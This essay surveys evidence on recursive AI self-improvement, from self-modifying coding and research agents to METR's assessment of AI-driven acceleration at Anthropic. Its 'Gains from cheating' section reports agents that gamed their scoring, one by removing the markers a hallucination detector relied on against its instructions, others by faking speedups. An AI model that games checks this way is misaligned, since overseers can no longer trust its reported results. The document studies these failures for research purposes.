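The dates of advances can't by themselves show whether self-improvement is speeding up progress, because progress can also speed up when companies hire more people or buy more chips. *From Grind to Grasp (2026)* proposes looking at how much work an improvement takes. A gain is recursive if a system helps build a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue from one system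 to the next. By this standard, a company whose research has become twice as fast would still have to show that its newest model made the next improvement easier, and that the model after it did the same.

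## Experiments in which language models improve themselves

Since 2025, researchers have had language models rewrite the programs they run in, write their own training data, edit their own weights and speed up the training of their successors. Such an experiment demonstrates recursive self-improvement if it passes three tests:

- Retention: the system keeps the change, so later versions start from it.
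- Transfer: the change raises performance on tasks that played no part in choosing it.
- Compounding: the change makes the next improvement easier, so the same effort achieves more.

A model that finds a better answer by thinking for longer fails the retention test, because it is no better at the next problem. A system that improves only on the tasks it practiced fails the transfer test. Compounding is the hardest to test, because it requires comparing how well two versions improve a system rather than how well they perform a task. Even if a system passes all three tests, its progress may not accelerate, because that also requires returns to research, *r*, above 1.

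Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use a similar distinction from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Weak self-improvement raises performance without changing the method of improvement, while strong self-improvement also improves the method. They write that no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong kind.

### Systems that rewrite code

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites any part of itself as soon as it can prove that the rewrite will help. In practice, nobody can produce such proofs, for example that a coding assistant will do better with a new search tool.

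Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system keeps a growing archive of coding agents, each consisting of a language model and a program that gives the model instructions and tools. Only the program changes. The first agent could run commands and view or overwrite whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent examines the logs of its attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

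On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The changes were ordinary engineering, such as replacing one passage in a file instead of the whole file, or making several attempts and having a model choose the best.

The archive retains improvements. The evidence that they transfer to other models and benchmarks is good but uneven. The best agent from the SWE-bench run, which had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 59.5 percent of tasks with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19 percent for the first agent. It also solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot tasks, twice the first agent's share. But the best agent from the Polyglot run gained only about one point when it used either Claude model instead of OpenAI's o3-mini.

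To test whether improvements compound, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the first agent did all the rewriting, so better agents never rewrote their successors. In another, they removed the archive, so the system always built on its newest working agent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
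| First agent does all the rewriting | 39% | 28% |
| No archive | 23% | 14% |

With a fixed agent modifying the code, the score on SWE-bench rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system, so almost two-thirds of the gain came without recursion. The other 11 points are evidence of compounding, as is the higher share of new agents that could still edit code (51 percent in the full system and 33 percent with the fixed agent). However, a run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks, and the comparison gives a single score for each version, so some of the gap could be luck. The archive made a bigger difference than self-improvement did, but people designed it and the agents could not change how it worked.

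*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at the company Weco AI, 2026) applied the idea to agents that do AI research tasks, such as training a small model to reach a target. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent works on the tasks with a fixed budget for each, so it can't raise its score by spending more. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the inner agent's code and keeps a rewrite only if the new version scores higher on data the inner agent never sees.

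In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The average grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two more runs kept only two and four rewrites. The final agent from the eight-day run also matched or beat the company's agent on four outside benchmarks. One of these, improving a weather-forecasting program, was unlike any of the practice tasks. One major change gave the model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history. This made prompts 7 to 50 times shorter, which can leave money for more attempts.

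These results show retention and transfer, but in the eight-day run the company's own agent, not the improved agents, wrote all 99 rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran an "ignition test", in which the best agent from the first 50 steps took over the outer loop. Over three runs it reached an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the company's agent did the rewriting. It got close to its final grade in about 20 steps rather than 40, but three runs are too few to tell whether that was chance, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

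El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, claimed that the gains in every experiment designed to test self-improvement had been modest and had levelled off after one or two cycles. AIDE² is a counterexample, since it accepted its seventh rewrite at step 85. He also objected that people still decide what such a system may change and how to score it, which is true of both AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine.

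Some other systems remove part of this limit. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two of them, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure that produces their modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This comes closer to measuring compounding than a benchmark score does, because an agent that fixes bugs well may still produce poor successors.

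### Gains from cheating

A system that selects its own changes by score may raise its score without getting better. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With very long inputs, the model sometimes wrote a tool call and an invented result as plain text instead of using the tool. To detect this, the researchers put special markers around real tool calls and searched the model's text for imitations of them.

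One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating, for example by deleting invented tool calls from the output. Another scored a perfect 2 after two changes, but it had removed the markers the detector relied on, against its instructions, and the model still invented results. The agents cheated more often when they could see the detection code.

Srikanth and colleagues measured cheating on a task that AIDE² had not practised, speeding up small programs that run on graphics chips. The agents saw how fast each program ran by itself. The researchers then put the programs into real training runs to see whether they were still faster. The first agent cheated in 21 of 38 cases (55 percent) and the final one in 12 (32 percent). The drop is encouraging because the selection had not directly rewarded honesty, but the sample is small and 32 percent is still a lot.

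The final agent also includes a fix to a faulty scoring program, which had marked every test case as failed whenever one failed. The fix was legitimate, but such a fix can raise an agent's grade without making it a better researcher. The results on outside benchmarks are therefore better evidence of improvement than the rise in the grade.

### Writing training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT, introduced SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training material. The model reads a short passage and writes notes on what follows from it. Standard training on those notes updates the weights of a copy of the model, which then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write notes that lead to correct answers.

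The researchers tested a model with 7 billion weights on new passages. It answered 33.5 percent of questions correctly after training on the passage alone, 39.7 percent when it also trained on its own notes, and 47 percent once reinforcement learning had improved its note-writing. Training on notes by GPT-4.1, a far stronger model, gave 46.3 percent. When the model learned several passages one after another, it tended to forget the earlier ones.

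SEAL meets the test for transfer, and the model keeps its skill at writing notes. It also shows a limited form of compounding, because the model gets better at a step in its own learning. But writing notes on a passage is a small part of building a better model, and people designed the rest of the procedure.

### Editing weights directly

SEAL still depends on a standard training procedure to change the weights. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) did without one in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems, and a programming workspace with all training blocked. The model could write code to change the weights and test the edited version, in up to 20 runs per session. It then submitted the edit or withdrew it.

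In the main series of eight sessions, the model submitted an edit in three and withdrew in five. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. Another raised it to 61.3 percent, and the third made no clear difference.

The best edit added 0.5 to one setting in each of 48 layers. According to the model's explanation, this made the layers' memory fade faster, so long reasoning got stuck less often. The original model often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, in one case writing the same sentence 549 times. The edit cut the share of answers that ran out of tokens from 33.6 to 26.1 percent, a fall about as large as the gain in accuracy. The edit therefore seems to have reduced this repetition rather than taught the model new mathematics.

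An earlier MIT experiment, described in The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), fits this reading. GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of a small model and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9 to 48.1 percent, mainly by stopping the model from repeating itself. GPT-6 Astra could not improve another small model that rarely repeated itself.

Smaller versions of Qwen3.5 failed. The one with 2 billion weights never made an edit. The one with 4 billion added random noise to its weights, solved nothing in its own tests and eventually withdrew the edit. The one with 9 billion also tried random changes but submitted the result, and its accuracy fell from 47.5 percent to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges as models get larger. The evidence is thin, because they describe only one session for each smaller model on its own weights. When the largest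 model worked with the same token limit as the others, it withdrew its edit too. It succeeded after they lowered the limit, which made each test quicker and so allowed more tests.

The largest model could also repair damage to a copy of itself. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one layer in the copy with noise, and the copy then solved nothing. The model found the damaged part and limited its extreme values, which raised the copy's accuracy to 33 percent, compared with 58.5 percent for the undamaged model. The model also changed 19 undamaged parts. Without those changes, the copy would have reached 55 percent.

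Fan and colleagues write that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the eight sessions, but the gains did not accumulate. Every session started from the original weights and differed only in its random seed, so none could build on an earlier one. Accuracy rose because the best edit happened to come last. If it had come first, replacing it with a later edit would have lowered accuracy. The experiment shows retention within each edited model and transfer to new maths problems. It does not test compounding, which would require the edited model to run the next session. The researchers leave that for future work. The Rio Times had found no independent replication by 26 November 2026.

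### Speeding up training

AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, improves the programs that AI development depends on. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, another program runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes.

AlphaEvolve made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23 percent faster on average, which cut the total training time by 1 percent. It also found a better way to assign jobs to the machines in Google's data centres, which recovers about 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. Google adopted both changes. The faster calculation also worked for input sizes not used in the search.

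AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so faster training of Gemini could in time lead to a better AlphaEvolve. This feedback from a system to the development of its successor is real but weak. Halving the training time would take 69 separate savings of 1 percent, and the easiest savings usually come first. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and wrote that the feedback takes months.

### Model collapse

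A common theoretical objection to self-improvement is that a model gets worse when it trains on its own output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate new training text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. One example began with a passage about medieval church towers, and by the ninth generation the output was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

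When each language model trains on text from the previous one, rare information disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence in a thousand, and each model trains on 1,000 of the previous model's sentences. The chance that none of those sentences mentions the fact is 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37 percent. Once a model has lost the fact, later models can't recover it from the text it generates.

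Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that model collapse happens because each generation's data replaces the data before it. Developers can instead keep the real data and add the new text to it. In a simple statistical model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so after 100 generations it is 100 times as large as at the start. With accumulation, the text from generation *n* makes up only 1/*n* of the data and adds at most 1/*n*² of the starting error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the error never grows by more than 65 percent. Accumulation also prevented collapse in experiments with language models and image models.

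This answers the claim that collapse is inevitable, but a model that avoids collapse does not necessarily improve. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite work by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, who found that even a tiny share of synthetic text can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The two results are compatible because a model's error can stay below a limit without falling.

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Hector Zenil and two colleagues argue that self-training alone cannot bring about a singularity, because nothing in it makes a successor model better rather than just different. If the same family of models proposes the changes, sets the targets and judges the results, a rising score may only mean that the models agree with each other more.

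They describe their thesis as narrower than a universal theorem that machines can never improve themselves. They accept that the share of outside data can shrink towards zero, provided that it shrinks slowly. In their simplest model, an outside share of *α* removes that fraction of the remaining error. If successive shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., the remaining error is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and falls towards zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ..., about half of the error remains forever.

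### What an outside check adds

A proof checker or a running program can identify which of a model's outputs are correct, which self-training alone cannot do. Suppose that a model solves 10 percent of a set of problems, and that a proof checker accepts only the correct solutions. The next model, trained on those solutions, can do better than the one that wrote them, even though the first model was usually wrong.

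A proof checker identifies which of a model's many attempts are right, which is useful because the model can't reliably do this itself. It adds no new information about the world, because a theorem already follows from its axioms. An experiment can also provide information that was in none of the training data. Neither has to involve people, and Zenil and colleagues point out that a machine could run experiments and submit its ideas to independent checks with little human help. They object to systems that never test their ideas against anything outside themselves.

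All the experiments above used an outside check, such as graded answers or a program that measured speed, so the theory of model collapse doesn't refute their results. The results also don't show that self-improvement would work without such a check.

An imperfect check can also fail as the problems get harder. Suppose it accepts every correct solution and 5 percent of the wrong ones. If the model solves 10 percent of the problems, 69 percent of the solutions that pass are correct. If it solves only 1 percent of a harder set, 17 percent of the solutions that pass are correct. A check that works for today's model may therefore be too weak for the problems that a better model would have to learn from.

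Some parts of AI research have no quick outside check. No program can check whether a question is worth a month of work, or whether a new test measures what it should. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite experiments in which models that revised their answers without outside feedback often made them worse, and others in which gains from self-criticism stopped after a few rounds. Those experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. Later reasoning models are better at catching their own mistakes, but largely because they were trained on problems with checkable answers, so it is unclear how far the skill extends to matters of judgement.

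*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Hao Wu and colleagues, 2026), a September survey that has not been peer reviewed, concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that existing studies "do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". It lists the main constraints as the quality of feedback, the need for independent validation and interactions between updates. Such interactions may explain why AIDE²'s final agent did worse than an earlier one on two of the four outside benchmarks. The survey's conclusion is fair, and the weight-editing preprint from November does not change it. The best evidence of compounding is still the 11-point gap in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, which would be much stronger evidence if the comparison were repeated several times with a current model.

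## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Each experiment with self-improving agents changed one program or one small model. An AI company can measure whether its research as a whole is improving its models faster than before, and how much of the speedup comes from AI. Outsiders had only the companies' own accounts of this until November 2026, when METR published a study of Anthropic that draws on the company's internal data.

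### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient Anthropic's training had become, and figures for computation, headcount, code and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

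The main published result is a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 (interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic had earlier calculated that its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 gained about 13.6 points a year. If that was the old rate, the new one is about 26 points a year.

METR judges that progress on "well-specified tasks" is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3. This judgement also draws on evidence METR could not publish. The range is rightly wider than the one for the index, which reflects the scatter in the scores but not the possibility that the index could be a poor measure of what the models can do.

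The estimate depends on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express reports that three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. Without them, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. Anthropic calculated that Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend, or about five months of progress at the old rate, while the later Claude Opus 4.7 scored only one point above it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the acceleration of 1.7 given in the technical documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 because METR's includes the newer models.

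METR's summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, gives reasons why the estimate of 1.9 could be too high or too low. It could be too high because the index favours tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If that progress was 20 percent below the rate one would normally expect, for example, the estimate should be about 1.5. It could be too low because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and because the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models are in practice.

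For an intelligence explosion, the most important caveat is that the acceleration may apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, as Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. If so, Anthropic's models could be getting better at programming twice as fast as before while their judgement about which experiments to run improves at the old pace.

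### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Anthropic used more computation each year, but steady growth of this kind had already produced the earlier, slower rate of progress.

New methods are a better rival explanation. By April 2026, Epoch AI had found an acceleration on three measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which people invented. But Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already run as a reasoning model in February 2025, so METR's comparison period includes about eight months of such models. Reasoning models can therefore explain part of the later acceleration, but probably not all of it. They would explain more if Anthropic kept expanding its reinforcement learning.

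METR's guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration is very uncertain. If it is right, and Anthropic's progress has doubled from one unit a year to two, AI provides 0.8 of the extra unit. Anthropic would make 1.2 units a year without AI, so AI makes its progress about 1.7 times as fast, not twice as fast. The same calculation gives about 1.2 times if the total acceleration is 1.3-fold and about 2.1 times if it is threefold.

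AI's share of the speedup also seems to have grown. METR thinks that other causes played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025, and that AI later became the main cause. Anthropic removed METR's reasons from the report.

Most of the gain comes from AI helping researchers rather than replacing them. According to CNA, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of model training, but saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. The growth models' assumption that AI does all the research therefore does not yet hold at Anthropic.

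### The threshold in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the company's safeguards to what its models can do, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the two conditions for meeting it. First, overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, it must be plausible that the speedup came from automating research rather than from more computation or other inputs.

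Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the full version.

She may be right, but METR's range of 1.3 to 3 extends well below the required 2. The baselines also differ. The policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR uses the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow period. A faster baseline would lower the ratio. But AI was probably already helping Anthropic's programmers a little by 2025, and removing that help from the baseline would raise the ratio.

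Anthropic's published estimates had been lower. According to Zvi, the company put the acceleration at 1.5 or more in its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the company's models as of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR also said that the August report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

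### What a doubling implies about researchers

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Models improve partly because companies use more computation to train them and partly because researchers find better algorithms. AI research affects mainly the second. If each contributed half of the old rate, and computation contributes the same as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms contributed two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Because METR's estimate and AI's share of it are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

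Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally and that each can partly replace the other, which gives this formula:

research output = √(labour × computation for experiments)

If computation stays fixed, doubling research output takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes more labour every month. Cotra therefore arrives at a rough figure of ten.

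She compares this to a time warp in which each researcher gets ten days for every day that passes outside. Ten ordinary colleagues would add less, because they would have to coordinate and would sometimes duplicate work.

The figure of ten depends heavily on the weight the formula gives to labour. Tripling research output takes only about five times as much labour if the weight is two-thirds instead of one-half, and 27 times as much if it is one-third. Cotra notes that her figure is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but this is weak confirmation, since METR regards the staff's answers as very weak evidence.

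Her reasoning is more useful as a test of the compute bottleneck. In the earlier example where the elasticity of substitution was 0.5, an unlimited number of researchers could at most double research input on fixed hardware. That is too little to make algorithms improve 2.5 or 3 times as fast. If METR's estimate is right, either researchers can make up for scarce experiments better than in that example, or something other than AI labour caused much of the speedup, and METR's published evidence doesn't show which.

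### What outsiders cannot check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything not already public. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts. According to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind those conclusions, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thinks they should. Even with the missing evidence, some questions would have remained open, because researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

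Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. The safety reason is serious, because a full account of how to double the pace of AI research would help anyone who wanted to do it. But both reasons support the same cuts, so outsiders can't tell how much either one mattered.

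Anthropic invited METR to do the study while preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives readers a reason to be wary. METR states in its *Featured Research* that it takes no payment for such assessments, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Its criticism of the August risk report is also some evidence of its independence. Investors may like a company that improves its products twice as fast, but the same finding brings Anthropic closer to a threshold in its own safety policy and invites regulation.

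Later assessments may be easier to check. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes a separate arrangement from October 2026 that lets six METR employees work with Anthropic's internal tools and publish without prior approval. Anthropic can still remove certain details, including some about its models' design.

### Trials with programmers

A randomised trial measures what AI adds more directly, because it compares similar tasks with and without AI. METR ran one in early 2025, and Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

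The programmers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted an even larger saving of almost 40 percent.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since much better models have come out. The people studied also knew their projects extremely well, so they had less to gain from help. But the results remain the clearest evidence that people can be wrong about whether AI makes them faster.

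METR (2026) repeated the trial with AI tools from late 2025. AI cut the time tasks took by an estimated 18 percent for programmers from the first trial (interval: a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase) and by an estimated 4 percent for newly recruited programmers (interval: a 15 percent cut to a 9 percent increase). Both intervals include no change, so AI may have made no difference. An 18 percent cut would make someone about 1.2 times as fast, far below the tenfold gain in Cotra's calculation.

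However, METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because of who took part and which tasks they brought. Programmers who expect AI to cut a task from a day to an hour have little reason to enter it in a trial that might randomly assign them to work without AI. This leaves the tasks where AI helps least. The problem gets worse as AI improves, so this kind of trial would be least reliable when the gains are largest.

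The comparison with Anthropic is also indirect. The trial used tools from late 2025, while Anthropic's researchers in October 2026 had unreleased models and could run them on a large scale. A company could run a better trial on itself by giving randomly chosen teams its newest model a month before the other teams, though the teams that waited would work more slowly.

### What people report about their own work

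In informal polls on Anthropic's messaging system, employees who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was twice the gain staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. Infobae reports that METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

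The second reason, which would apply even if every answer were accurate, is that faster programming doesn't shorten the rest of a project. Suppose a project needs four weeks of programming and four weeks of training runs. If AI makes the programming 12 times as fast, every programmer could truthfully report a twelvefold gain, but the project would still take about 4.3 weeks instead of 8, which is less than twice as fast.

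In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey in its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. The November study suggests this last objection was a good one.

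METR (2026) surveyed a larger group of 349 technical workers. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. The gap makes sense because people use AI for many tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who asks for ten extra graphs gets them much faster than by hand, but may need only one.

The same survey respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. They gave the 2025 figure from memory a year later, and the trial gives reason to distrust it. The programmers in that trial believed AI had cut their time by 20 percent, which would make them 1.25 times as fast, but they were slower. The survey respondents did other jobs and were estimating value, not speed, so they could still be right, but the trial shows that people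 can perceive a modest gain when there is none.

Self-reports still have some use, because people know which tasks they now hand to AI and which they still do themselves. If most of Anthropic's researchers had said that AI made no difference, METR's estimate would be hard to believe. But people can only estimate how long their work would have taken without AI, and this gets harder as AI does more of it, since they have fewer recent tasks done without AI to compare with.

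### What the companies count

Companies also publish direct measurements of their code output. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude produced more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. It also reported that contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the second figure implies. The gain in research must be smaller than the eightfold increase in code, because people use more code per project when code is easier to write. Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In every model, coding agents made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He presents this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

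The argument depends mostly on the assumption about quality. A model can write 200 lines where a careful programmer would write 50, and it can write tests and small tools that nobody would have paid a person to write. Anthropic's two figures also suggest that Claude's code mostly adds to what people used to write rather than replacing it. If total output is eight times what it was and people write just under 20 percent of it, they write up to 1.6 times as much code as before. The value of the extra code is unknown.

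In September, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research that Claude "leads". The estimate rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Claude still works under human supervision when it "leads" by the index's definition. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and they could overrate what models do.

Even if the 26 percent of the work took no time and the other 74 percent took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. A doubling in speed would therefore have to come largely from work that people still lead with Claude's help. This fits METR's finding that assistance has mattered more than autonomy so far.

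OpenAI's agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23 to 46 percent, but how much time this saves depends on how long it takes to check whether an agent has succeeded. If a task takes a person three hours and checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, trying the agent first reduces the average time to only 2.8 hours at 23 percent success. At 46 percent, it reduces the average to 2.1 hours, so the work goes 1.4 times as fast. A steady rise in success can therefore bring little benefit for a long time and then quite a lot. OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities, so the figures measure how often agents complete tasks that people chose.

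In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original papers' authors rejected both papers the agents wrote. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar result. Two case studies can't show how often agents fail, and people who have worked on a question may judge other answers to it harshly. Still, the result matches what METR found at Anthropic, where AI did much of the work but did not yet make the most important contributions alone.

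### Whether the speed-up is growing

A single figure for the past year can't show whether the pace keeps rising, as it would in an explosion. An average of 1.9 times the earlier pace could mean that Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times as fast all year, or that it was 1.4 times as fast in the first half and 2.4 times in the second. Only the rising pace would suggest that each gain is making the next one come sooner.

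The published estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 do not show a rising trend, because the first was a minimum and the step from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding unreleased models to the data. METR mentions evidence that some growth rates have risen further recently. That would be the most relevant evidence, but the public can't examine it.

Other measures have risen. Staff at Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from AI, then a sixfold and later a twelvefold gain, and the share of research led by Claude rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. These figures are good evidence that AI is doing more of the research, but not that the models are improving at an ever faster rate, because the remaining human work and the experiments may hold progress back more as the rest speeds up.

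Cotra calculates that if the acceleration of AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Zvi thinks Anthropic could be less than a year from full recursive self-improvement. He quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's automation figures to nearly full automation of its research by the end of 2027. In September, more than 20 researchers, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, were more cautious, reporting that some tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028.

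Todd's projection is the shakiest of these. Claude's share rose about 26-fold in six months, to 26 percent, but it has to level off because it can't exceed 100 percent, and the last few percent may include the hardest decisions. Agents that complete month-long projects also wouldn't achieve full automation if people still had to choose the projects.

Zvi supports his forecast by writing that no clear bottlenecks are in the way. METR itself says only that it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computation or data over the next 12 months. It says it is not confident in this view, which changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic removed the analysis behind METR's finding. Naam thinks the self-improvement loop is still far too weak to sustain itself, and draws on data from real research tasks that METR's index does not cover.

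Another year of data would make these forecasts easier to judge, and two years would make them much easier. If Anthropic's models keep gaining about 26 points a year on the company's index, AI will have sped up research once, and progress will continue at the new pace. If they gain 40 or 50 points by October 2027 without faster growth in computation, the case that each speedup in AI research leads to further speedups will be much stronger.

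## Whether such systems would make people unnecessary

An AI company could automate all its research and still need electricians to wire its data centres. The last step of the argument from GPT-4 is that people would become unnecessary, which Good presented as a promise when he called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make. "Unnecessary" can mean at least three things:

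- Machines can do all the work that people do.
- Employers no longer pay people to do it.
- States and companies no longer depend on people, and so have less reason to serve them.

AI systems could outperform people without eliminating their paid work. Chess programs have been better than every human player for about twenty years, but people still pay to watch grandmasters. Losing paid work also wouldn't necessarily leave people without political influence. Pensioners earn no wages, but governments try to please them because they vote.

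The later ones can also come true before the earlier ones. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that employers may stop training people in skills they expect AI to take over, even before AI has those skills. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) describes an economy in which people still have jobs, but half of them could stop working without anyone noticing much.

### Tests of paid work

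In September 2025, OpenAI published GDPval, a test of whether models can do professional work. Experienced people from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. Each task requires a finished product, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared a model's product with a human expert's without knowing which was which. They rated the product of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's on just under half of these tasks. In December, OpenAI reported a figure of about 71 percent for GPT-5.2.

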